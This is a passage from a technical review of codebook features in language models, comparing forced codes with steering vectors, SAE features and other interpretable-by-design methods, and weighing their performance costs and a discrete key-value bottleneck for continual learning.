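The examples needed to make a steering vector are cheap. For the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues had language models write 144 examples per concept, half of them showing the concept, for less than a cent. Tuning takes more effort because the researcher has to pick a layer and a strength. A strength that is too low does nothing, and one that is too high ruins the text. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept.

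Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes don't require this search over strengths, because each code has a fixed size and the user only has to substitute it in.

### A forced code is a vector with a few fixed strengths

Suppose that a topic code $t$ belongs to a head with projection matrix $W$, and that $m$ copies of it displace a set $R$ of $m$ codes that the head would otherwise have used. The residual stream then changes by

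$$\Delta h = m\,W t \;-\; W\sum_{i \in R} c_i$$

The term $m\,Wt$ is a steering vector along $Wt$ with strength $m$. The rest of the formula removes what the displaced codes would have added, which differs from token to token.

Removing the replaced code can change the output a lot. In the earlier four-code example, forcing $(0, 1)$ in place of the weaker match changed the output from $(1.6, 0.8)$ to $(1, 1)$. Adding $(0, 1)$ as a steering vector with strength 1 gives $(1.6, 1.8)$. Forcing the code raises the second entry by only 0.2 because the code it replaced already pointed partly in the same direction.

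Tamkin and colleagues are partly right. Training sets the size of each code, so the user starts from a scale that later layers received during training, whereas the natural scale of a steering vector is unknown. But $m$ is still a strength setting, which can take any whole value from 1 to 8 on each head, and the user also decides how many topic codes to force and on how many heads. The topic results differed greatly between the mild method and eight copies, so a user who wants the best balance between topic and text quality still has to search, though over fewer values than with a steering vector.

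Tamkin and colleagues argue for the claim but did not test it, and AxBench does not include a codebook model. A fair test would steer the same base model with both methods and allow each the same number of trial generations.

Forcing a code is most similar to clamping, which sets one SAE feature to a chosen value. If the feature's strength on a token is $z$ and its direction is $d$, clamping it to $\alpha$ changes the activation by $(\alpha - z)\,d$. A code allows only the values 0 and 1, unless the user adds copies. Because the two methods are similar, the evidence on SAE steering is the best available guide to how forcing codes might compare with simpler methods.

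### How SAE features fare against simple baselines

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. A language model gave every steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0. For each concept, they chose the steering strength using five of the ten instructions and scored it on the other five.

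They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. For prompting, a language model did the detecting.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.62 | – |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 | 0.94 |
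| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection on the examples | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Direction of a linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting performed best, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, did much better than the plain steering vector. The plain vector beat the SAE feature in 59% of comparisons.

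The AxBench result most relevant to codes is that a method can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but left steering slightly worse. No method in the table detected concepts better than the linear classifier, yet every other method steered better. Tamkin and colleagues chose their topic codes by the tokens that activated them, which is a form of detection. Their topic experiments show that the method can work, but AxBench suggests that many codes with convincing labels would steer poorly.

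Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for SAEs. They labelled the features of SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts. For example, a feature was labelled "baseball" if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted whether the post had that tag. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer, discarding rare tags and features that showed little sign of affecting the output. For each match, they generated 400 texts, 20 at each of 20 steering strengths.

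On several forums, the features steered about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, but prompting did better. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score comes from Wu's 500 concepts, while the SAE scores come from forum tags, which are simple topics. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts. The chosen features beat randomly chosen ones even when both kept their original labels, which is better evidence that the selection helped.

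Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they tuned the strength for each feature, while Wu's group used one value throughout. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept, so this difference probably explains little. The labels were more likely the main problem. Wu and colleagues blame part of the poor SAE result on automatic labels that describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Codes labelled by reading short snippets of text could have the same problem.

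Strong steering also has a drawback that the topic counts for codes don't measure. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength lowered the instruction-following rating for every method they tested. The concept rating kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so stronger steering there eventually lowered both ratings. On AxBench's scale, a steered story that makes no sense could score zero even if it mentions a dragon. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a controlled form of damage, more useful for checking what a feature does than for use in a product.

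### Finding the place to act

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that the usual advice to add a steering vector at a middle layer can fail completely. Billa applied the model's output step directly to each layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers, and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. He then compared this accuracy with how much a steering vector could raise the probability of a target answer.

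Across 24 families of two-answer concepts and five models, the peak accuracy predicted the best steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering worked well for the continent a place belongs to, where the vector raised the target's probability by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering had little effect for the concept of whether a number is odd or even, with typical changes below 0.01. In one demonstration, a vector at the recommended layer changed answers of "London" to "Paris", while the same procedure at the middle layer did nothing.

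A small trained network could read the answers out of the middle layer of the smaller Gemma model, so the information was there, but not in a form that pointed towards the output words. Steering at that layer was also less efficient. Billa measured efficiency as the gain in the target's probability divided by the disturbance to 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the better layer and 0.09 at the middle one.

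These results cover only concepts whose answer is a single token, and the prediction depended on careful matching. Across five less uniform families, the correlation between accuracy and steerability was 0.18, which could have been due to chance. But in Billa's own test, steering from the middle layer worked well for refusing a request, which is a broader behaviour.

Each code in a codebook model belongs to one head in one layer, which partly settles where to intervene. The user searches over codes instead of layers, by reading or by pattern matching. The head where a code is easiest to recognise may not be the head where it has the most effect. For example, the TokFSM heads had codes for particular states, but swapping those codes changed the predictions much less than swapping the codes in the MLP blocks.

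An attention code always adds the same vector $Wc$ to the stream, so applying the output step once to each code's vector would show which words that code promotes directly. This would take little compute and no generated text, but it would miss codes that act through later layers, which may include many topic codes in a 24-layer model.

*REAL* (2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, uses vector quantization only to decide where and how strongly to steer. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small vector-quantized autoencoder on the activations of each head or layer. A shared codebook divides each compressed activation into a part related to the behaviour and a part unrelated to it. The method then scores each head by how well its compressed activations separate responses that show the behaviour from responses that violate it, and uses the score to select heads and set the steering strength.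 It steers by adding an ordinary vector with a continuous strength to each selected head.

*REAL* reports better steering across eight Llama and Qwen models and nine datasets. On truthfulness, it improved on inference-time intervention (ITI), an established method that also pushes along truthfulness directions, by a relative 20% on average and 81.5% at most. The absolute gains depend on how well ITI did. The comparison tests the whole procedure, so the codebook's own contribution could be small. Still, the results suggest that quantization can help locate a behaviour even when its codes aren't used as switches. They don't support replacing the continuous push with a discrete one.

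### Why some concepts don't steer

Steering vectors work for some behaviours and fail for others, even with a good layer and strength. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples differed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example lay far apart along the steering vector. Seven wordings of the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that vectors fail when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour.

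Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and to six models from three families. For each dataset they measured steerability as the slope of a line, namely how much the model's preference for the wanted answer grew with each unit of strength. They compared it with a signal-to-noise ratio:

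$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \text{tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and the denominator is the sum of the variances within the two groups. Suppose the positive examples lie at $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ and the negative ones at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Then $\mu = (2, 0)$, each group has a variance of 1, and the ratio is $4/2 = 2$. If the second entries were 3 and −3 instead, $\mu$ would be the same, but each variance would be 9 and the ratio would fall to $4/18 \approx 0.22$.

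The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the concept's true direction, the ratio mostly reflected how closely the computed vector matched that direction. It depended little on how many other features were active and not at all on how much the features overlapped. Many failures therefore probably come from a vector that mixes the concept with whatever else differed between the two sets of examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that the evidence is correlational and that they scored multiple-choice answers without checking whether free-form text stayed fluent.

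A code doesn't depend on a set of contrasting examples, so it avoids contamination from them, but a single code can still mix several concepts. Codes might have an advantage where a concept doesn't lie along a straight line, because different codes could cover different parts of it. Forcing one code on every token would lose that advantage, which depends on using different codes for different parts of the concept.

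### Degrees, combinations and the price of entry

A steering vector gives finer control than forcing codes because its strength can take any value, including negative values that push the model away from a concept. A codebook user can switch a code off, which makes the head fall back on its next-best matches, but the design has no way to push against a concept. Coarse control may be enough for a topic, but a user would probably want adjustable strength for politeness or confidence.

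Steering vectors are hard to combine. According to *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026), most attempts blend the separate vectors, which tends to make them interfere. One remedy forces the vectors to be perpendicular, but then adding a behaviour requires recomputing all of them. Another adds each vector at a different layer. Radevski's group trained artificial input tokens instead of changing activations. They used one token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French or within 50 words, and another that means "and". In their tests, this satisfied several constraints at once more often than combined activation steering or written instructions did.

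Codes look convenient for combining concepts because they already exist, so adding a second concept requires no recomputation. If the two concepts' codes belong to different heads, both can be on at full size. If they belong to the same head, they must share its eight places, and the method that replaces all eight has room for only one of them. Even codes on separate heads add to the same residual stream, where later layers can fail to distinguish them, as happens with two blended steering vectors. Tamkin and colleagues steered towards one topic at a time, so how often this happens is unknown.

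The largest practical difference is that a codebook model has to be retrained before anyone can force a code. Retraining changes the model even when no code is forced, and usually makes it slightly weaker. A steering vector leaves the weights alone, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model exactly. In return for retraining, the user gets a set of candidate codes without having to name a concept in advance, which could suit someone exploring what a model represents. Someone who already knows the concept can write 144 examples for a steering vector, or just a prompt.

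### Named concepts in a medical test

Steerling-8B is a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether overwriting these values could correct the model's medical errors. The model read patient messages and had to spot those that needed urgent action. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85.

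For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts that best separated caught from missed cases of the same kind, leaving out the case itself. They set these concepts to five levels from 0 to 1, and also to values typical of cases the model had caught. As a control, they overwrote randomly chosen concepts. They tested other methods on Qwen 2.5, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters. In the full set of 400 messages, it had missed 79 dangerous cases and caught 65.

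| Model and intervention | Missed cases corrected | Caught cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high typical values | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, SAE features at typical values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
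| Qwen, steering vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Overwriting the named concepts made more cases wrong than it corrected, and did no better than overwriting random ones. Switching the hazard concepts off had nearly the same effect as turning them up, which would be surprising if their values controlled how alert the model is to danger. Some of the changes may be due to random sampling instead of the concepts. The baseline answers were sampled, and Basu and colleagues specify deterministic generation only for the steering vector and one other method, so repeating the Steerling test with no intervention might also have changed some answers.

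The steering vector did best, but its result is probably inflated because Basu and colleagues built it from the same caught and missed cases they tested it on. At strength 1, it corrected 5 cases, while a random direction corrected 7. The SAE's failure is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because they trained it on only about 63,000 tokens and it had 1,455 features active per token, which is hardly sparse. A simple classifier using Qwen's activations could tell dangerous from harmless cases almost perfectly, so here too a model could contain information that was easy to detect but hard to turn into better answers.

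Steerling's concepts have continuous values and got their names from supervised training. Both differences should have made them easier to use than codes that people label afterwards. Correcting a judgement is also harder than bringing up a topic, so the result doesn't contradict the football and dragon experiments. But it does show why those experiments needed a random control. Without the random concepts in the third row of the table, 17 corrected cases would have looked like a modest success.

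## How much language-modelling performance does the bottleneck cost?

A model retrained with codebooks usually predicts text less well than the original. Tamkin and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia articles for several codebook versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model and the next smaller Pythia model, which has 160 million parameters, on the same articles without codebooks.

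| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 11.1 | – | 50.5% |
| 410M, heads, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 12.8 | 15% | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP blocks in 16 groups, $k = 64$ | 2.57 | 13.1 | 17% | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 15.2 | 36% | 46.8% |
| 410M, heads, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 15.5 | 39% | 46.7% |
| 410M, MLP blocks, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 20.7 | 86% | 42.5% |

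Tamkin and colleagues used the version with $k = 8$ on its attention heads when they labelled codes and forced them on. This version's perplexity is 39% higher than that of the model without codebooks, and it predicts text about as well as the plain 160-million-parameter model.

*Codebook Features* describes this as "only modest degradation in performance". That is fair given how tight the bottleneck is, since each head passes on at most 91 bits per token and the model still loses less than four percentage points of accuracy. The loss is harder to call modest relative to the model's size. The codebooks add about 246 million parameters, and the resulting network of some 656 million parameters performs like one a quarter of its size.

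The gap can also be priced in training compute, the amount of arithmetic spent on training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained ordinary next-token models of many sizes and found that the best achievable loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. On that curve, the codebook model's loss corresponds to a model trained with

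$$\left(\frac{2.74}{2.41}\right)^{1/0.060} \approx 8.5$$

times less compute. This is a rough conversion, because their models trained on web text and the codebook models were tested on Wikipedia.

Raising $k$ to 64 on the heads closes more than half of the gap in loss but lets about six times as many bits through each head. Tamkin and colleagues did not analyse the codes of that model, so we don't know whether its codes are as readable as those of the model with $k = 8$.

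MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ hurt performance the most. One reason may be that they are the tightest bottleneck, letting through little more than half as many bits per layer as the heads do with $k = 8$. Grouping, together with a higher learning rate for the codebooks and 1,024 active codes per token, reduced perplexity from 20.7 to 13.1.

Tamkin and colleagues do not report a Wikipedia model with codebooks on both its attention heads and its MLP blocks. Such a model would probably perform worse than one with codebooks on only the heads or only the MLP blocks.

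Tamkin and colleagues also print sample continuations and judge that the codebook models' text looks comparable to the base model's. Given the prompt "The war was fought", the base model wrote about the Ottoman Turks and Hungary, while the version with codebooks on its heads wrote that the victorious Allies suffered a terrible defeat on both fronts. They note that none of the models is factually reliable, and one sample from each is too little to compare them.

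### Children's stories

The cost was much lower in the one-layer model of children's stories.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, as downloaded | 1.82 | 6.2 | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no codebooks | 1.57 | 4.8 | 59.3% |
| Codebooks on heads, $k = 8$ | 1.66 | 5.3 | 57.9% |
| Codebook on MLP block, $k = 100$ | 1.57 | 4.8 | 59.5% |

Both codebook versions perform better than the pretrained model, but they were also fine-tuned, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues also included a model fine-tuned without codebooks, to account for differences in how they prepared the data, such as padding. Compared with that model, codebooks on the attention heads raise perplexity by about 9%, while the codebook on the MLP block does not raise it.

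The same kind of MLP codebook raised perplexity by 86% on Wikipedia. With only one layer, quantization errors can't build up as they can over 24 layers. The stories are also simple, so 100 codes may be enough for what the MLP block needs to add. The codebook may also offset some of the loss by adding capacity. Its 10,000 codes of 1,024 numbers add about 10 million parameters to a model that had 21 million. Tamkin and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate these explanations.

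Quantizing both parts of the layer appears to reduce performance more. The small Hugging Face model described earlier has codebooks on both, and its loss of 2.13 would correspond to a perplexity of 8.4, though that may not be comparable with the figures in the table.

### The synthetic task

Tamkin and colleagues report a range of models with codebooks on both the heads and the MLP blocks only for TokFSM, a dataset of digit sequences from a 100-state machine.

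| Codebooks on | $k$ | $C$ | Loss | Next digits predicted correctly | Valid transitions generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
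| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

Adding codebooks to the attention heads alone barely reduced performance, even with a single code per head. Adding them to the MLP blocks as well, with $k = 1$, barely changed the loss or the share of digits predicted correctly, but more than a third of the transitions the model generated were ones the machine never makes.

On this task, a small rise in loss can accompany this many errors. Each state has ten equally likely exits, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ per transition, or 1.15 per digit. Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on the valid exits, spread evenly, so that each gets 0.08. Its loss is then $-\ln 0.08 = 2.53$ per transition, or 1.26 per digit. The loss per digit is only 0.11 higher, but one in five generated transitions is invalid.

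The model with $k = 1$ had a loss of 1.269, close to this example, but an even lower share of valid transitions. This may be because it was continuing its own output, in which earlier mistakes had produced sequences unlike its training data. Average loss on real text doesn't measure that kind of failure, and Tamkin and colleagues report no similar test of generated text for the English models.

Performance recovered as $k$ rose, but at $k = 128$ there is little bottleneck left. Each head in this model outputs 32 numbers, which take 512 bits at 16 bits each, while 128 codes from 20,000 can carry about 1,100 bits. The codebook size also changes in the table, so the results don't isolate the effect of $k$.

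The clearest interpretability results come from the model with $k = 1$ on both parts of the layer, which performed worst. Tamkin and colleagues did not examine the codes as closely in the models that nearly match the original network. Nobody has measured how precision changes as $k$ rises and performance recovers, which is what someone choosing $k$ would most want to know.

### What happens when parts of the recipe are missing

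Tamkin and colleagues also trained versions with codebooks on the attention heads but without part of the normal procedure. The table gives the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly for the two English models and the percentage of valid transitions for TokFSM.

| Version | Children's stories | TokFSM | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 57.9 | 96.4 | 46.2 |
| Random starting weights instead of pretrained ones | 55.7 | 52.4 | 38.5 |
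| Original weights frozen, codebooks trained on the language-model loss | 47.1 | 58.5 | 31.2 |
| Original weights frozen, codebooks trained only to reconstruct | 51.7 | 43.4 | 28.4 |

The Wikipedia figure for the full procedure is half a point lower than the one in the main results, apparently for the same model, so differences of that size mean little.

Freezing the original weights was the most damaging change for both English models. The Wikipedia model did almost eight points worse when trained from random weights, but this is weak evidence that codebooks are hard to train from scratch, because the run lasted only 20,000 steps and the pretrained model had already learned from far more text. An ordinary transformer trained from scratch for the same number of steps would also have done worse, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report that control.

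The TokFSM task is small enough for a network without codebooks to reach 97%, but a codebook model of the same size trained from random weights reached only 52%. This suggests that codebooks make early learning harder, perhaps because the codes have to settle while the activations they represent are still changing quickly. A better learning rate might have closed some of the gap.

### Speed and size

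Codebooks also slow the model down because every head has to search its codebook for every token. Tamkin and colleagues measured how many tokens per second two models generated on an A100 GPU, with and without FAISS, a library for fast similarity search.

| Model | No codebooks | Codebooks with FAISS | Codebooks, comparing every code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 57.5 | 37.4 | 27.9 |
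| 410 million parameters | 14.8 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

The larger model lost 69% of its speed with the plain method and 51% with FAISS. The smaller one lost 51% and 35%.

The extra arithmetic accounts for only part of the slowdown. If the larger model had the default codebooks, each head compared 64 numbers with 10,000 codes, which takes 640,000 multiplications, or 246 million per token over 384 heads. A transformer does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or about 410 million here, so the arithmetic should have grown by 60%, but the time per token more than tripled. Finding the eight largest of 10,000 similarities in every head and moving the codes through memory probably account for much of the rest.

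Tamkin and colleagues expect approximate search and custom code to reduce the slowdown. Deleting dead codes would also help if the Wikipedia model has as many of them as the synthetic one, but they don't report trying it. They consider the models fast enough for real-time use. That may be true at 410 million parameters, but a doubling of running costs would matter to a company serving a model to many users.

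### What other methods cost

An SAE doesn't reduce the language model's performance when researchers only read its features. Performance drops when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, because later layers lose whatever the SAE failed to reproduce.

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of that price. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which studied SAEs on models up to GPT-4, found that the error fell as a power law in training compute. But it also warned against comparing errors between SAEs of different sizes, because an SAE with more features has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. Researchers therefore often put the reconstruction into the model and measure the language-model loss, usually as a score:

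$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0 means it is no better than removing the activation.

The score can be high even when the loss rises substantially. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.41, and removing one layer's activation raises it to 8.41. If the SAE's reconstruction gives a loss of 2.71, the score is $5.7/6 = 0.95$, even though the loss has risen by 0.30. That is almost as much as the 0.33 increase that 384 codebooks with $k = 8$ caused in the Wikipedia model.

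Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, tested a very small model, with 3 million parameters and eight layers, trained on children's stories. An SAE on its second-to-last layer scored 0.63, using about seven features per token. This SAE is too small and sparse to be a good guide to SAEs on large models, but it shows that one SAE in one layer can considerably reduce language-modelling performance when the model hasn't adapted to it. Steering avoids most of this loss, because clamping a feature can leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

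Ferrao and colleagues mainly tested a way to make models readable without a permanent bottleneck. During training, they use extra weights to select the $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units in each group and switch the others off. Training minimises the sum of the losses with and without this restriction. They then remove the extra weights, which leaves an ordinary transformer that runs at normal speed. They criticise codebook features for slowing the model down and for fitting badly with existing software.

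Their baseline had a perplexity of 5.73, and the eight restricted versions had perplexities of 6.47 to 6.97, a rise of 13% to 22%, though they report a maximum of 20%. Tighter restrictions did not reliably raise perplexity more, since both the highest and the lowest perplexity came from models with $k = 8$, the loosest setting. With the restriction, the part of the network responsible for one simple grammatical task shrank from 79 connections to between 30 and 70, and a language model's explanations of individual neurons became slightly more accurate, with the mean score rising from 0.41 to 0.46. Tamkin and colleagues claim larger gains for codes over neurons, but the two groups measured different things.

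Madsen and colleagues put a single interpretable concept layer between the last layer of the transformer and its output step. The concept layer expresses the activation as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. They trained their largest model, Steerling-8B, which was used in the medical test in the previous section, with the concept layer from the start. They report that the model scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

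They describe the concept layer's effect on performance as a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with scale. Their evidence comes from smaller models trained with and without the layer. For next-token models, adding it changed the exponent relating loss to compute from −0.060 to −0.070. But curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart, and if these trends continued, the models with the layer would eventually overtake the ones without it. Madsen and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the same list of concepts takes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. The layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% at 8 billion. The results suggest that the penalty shrinks as models grow, but they don't establish how large it is at 8 billion parameters, where the comparison is with other groups' models.

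The performance loss is small partly because the concept layer isn't a strict bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues tried dropping the remainder to force all information through the concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much capability. In Steerling-8B, the named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the output scores. In a survey of models that are interpretable by design, Gao and colleagues describe such side channels as giving up some faithfulness to preserve capability. The continuous residual stream in codebook features has a similar role.

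| Method | Where it acts | Did the model train with it? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks, $k = 8$ | All 384 heads | Yes, by fine-tuning | Perplexity up 39% |
| Codebooks trained only to reconstruct | All 384 heads | No | Accuracy down from 50.5% to 28.4% |
| SAE in a 3-million-parameter model | One layer | No | Score of 0.63 |
| Self-ablation | All layers, during training only | Yes, from scratch | Perplexity up 13% to 22% |
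| Concept layer in Steerling-8B | One place, before the output | Yes, from scratch | Benchmarks within about 10% of models with more compute |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the methods. A method that changes one place in a network should reduce performance less than one that changes every layer, but it also explains less of the computation. Steerling's concept layer, for instance, describes only the last step and leaves everything before it as opaque as in any other transformer. The methods also differ in whether the model could adapt to the constraint, which usually makes the drop in performance smaller but changes the model under study. The base models and test texts differ too.

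The methods could be compared by the size of the plain model that each one matches in performance. Only Tamkin and colleagues report the figures needed for this. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of model size between their two plain models, their version with $k = 64$ on its attention heads matches a plain model of about 270 million parameters.

### Larger models

The largest model in the 2024 version of *Codebook Features* still has 410 million parameters, and Gao and colleagues call the method's behaviour at larger scales "an open question". No one appears to have published a larger language model with codebook bottlenecks in its layers.

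Researchers have used codebooks with larger models, but not as bottlenecks inside the layers. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* covers a 7-billion-parameter model, but that model never received the codes, so its performance could not change. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned written chains of reasoning into images, compressed the images into sequences of codes, and added the codes to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. The model learned to write these tokens before its answer instead of reasoning in words, which made the reasoning up to 20 times shorter. They tested the method on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The codes are part of the text that the model reads and writes, and its activations remain continuous, so the results don't show how well a large model would perform with quantized layers.

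Codebooks should take up a smaller share of a model's parameters as models grow. For a fixed codebook size $C$, the attention codebooks hold one number for every combination of layer, code and entry in the residual stream, so their total grows in proportion to the width of the stream, while the rest of a transformer grows with the square of the width. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which typically has about 8 billion parameters, would need $32 \times 10{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.3$ billion numbers for its attention codebooks, or 16% of its size instead of 60%. This assumes that 10,000 codes per head are still enough. The larger codebooks that Tamkin and colleagues suggest would offset some of the reduction.

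The bottleneck's effect on prediction in larger models is harder to guess. Larger models have more heads per layer, so more codes pass at each layer, but they also have more layers in which errors can accumulate. They also tend to predict better because they make finer distinctions, which a fixed number of codes may blur. Even if the gap in loss stayed at 0.33, it would correspond to a larger difference in compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. On the curve used earlier, a gap of 0.33 above a loss of 2.41 corresponds to 8.5 times less compute, while the same gap above a loss of 2.0 corresponds to almost 13 times less.

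The published results don't show even a rough trend with model size. Tamkin and colleagues timed a 70-million-parameter codebook model but reported no loss for it, and their other English model differs from the Wikipedia model in its data as well as its size. A useful next step would be to fit the same codebooks to several sizes of Pythia model, from 70 million to a few billion parameters, and measure each model's loss with and without them. That would take far less compute than training a large model from scratch, because the Pythia models are already trained.

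## What is gained by splitting each code into a key and a value?

In codebook features, the same vector determines which activations select a code and serves as the code's output, so training that improves the output also changes which activations select the code. *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses separate vectors, a key for matching and a value for the output.

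The key-value split was designed for continual learning, in which a network trains on new data in stages and can't return to the old data. Ordinary networks tend to lose what they learned in earlier stages, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### From input to prediction

The bottleneck sits after a pretrained image encoder, whose weights stay frozen. It makes a prediction in five steps:

1. The encoder turns an image into one vector $z$, which has 2,048 numbers in the case of ResNet-50, a standard image network.
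2. A set of $G$ fixed random matrices projects $z$ down to $G$ short vectors of 14 numbers each. The paper calls these heads, but they have nothing to do with attention heads.
3. Each short vector has its own codebook, where it selects the nearest key.
4. The codebook returns the value paired with that key.
5. The model averages the $G$ values and turns the average into class probabilities with a softmax.

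With $R_g$ for the random matrices, $\kappa_{g,i}$ for the keys and $v_{g,i}$ for the values, the steps after the encoder are

$$i_g = \arg\min_i \|R_g z - \kappa_{g,i}\|, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} v_{g,i_g}\Big)$$

The main experiments used 256 codebooks of 4,096 pairs each, about a million in total. Each value has one number per class, so it works like a set of votes.

Träuble and colleagues set the keys before training on the task. They ran unlabelled images through the encoder, moved each key to a moving average of the short vectors nearest to it, and relocated keys that attracted too few. They then froze the keys. Because nothing before the lookup trains, the design needs no straight-through estimator. Only the values learn, and an image with label $y$ (1 for its class, 0 for the others) changes only the values it fetched:

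$$v_{g,i_g} \leftarrow v_{g,i_g} - \frac{\eta}{G}\,(p - y)$$

### Learning cats, then dogs

Suppose the encoder turns a cat photograph into $(2, 1)$ and a dog photograph into $(1, 2)$. A linear classifier multiplies the vector by one set of weights for "cat" and another for "dog", and predicts the class with the larger score. All weights start at zero. Training on the cat photograph until the "cat" score is 10 higher than the "dog" score gives the weights $(2, 1)$ for "cat" and $(-2, -1)$ for "dog".

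The classifier then trains only on the dog. Each step moves the "cat" weights away from $(1, 2)$ and the "dog" weights towards it. When the "dog" score leads by 10 on the dog photograph, the "cat" weights are $(0.2, -2.6)$ and the "dog" weights are $(-0.2, 2.6)$. The cat photograph now scores −2.2 for "cat" and 2.2 for "dog", so the classifier gives "cat" a probability of about 1%. Training on the dog undid the training on the cat because both photographs use the same weights.

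A key-value bottleneck with one codebook and keys at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ avoids this. The cat selects the first key, and training sets that key's value to $(5, -5)$, which gives "cat" a lead of 10. The dog selects the second key, and training sets that key's value to $(-5, 5)$. The first value hasn't changed, so the model still recognises the cat.

This protection depends on the two classes selecting different keys. If dogs also landed near $(2, 0)$, training on them would overwrite the cat's value just as it overwrote the linear weights. Using many codebooks reduces the risk. If cats and dogs shared keys in a quarter of the codebooks, and training completely reversed the values there, the average value for a cat would still be $(2.5, -2.5)$.

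### What the theorem says

Träuble and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the model's expected loss when something shifts its inputs, such as a change in lighting. The bound is the sum of up to four terms:

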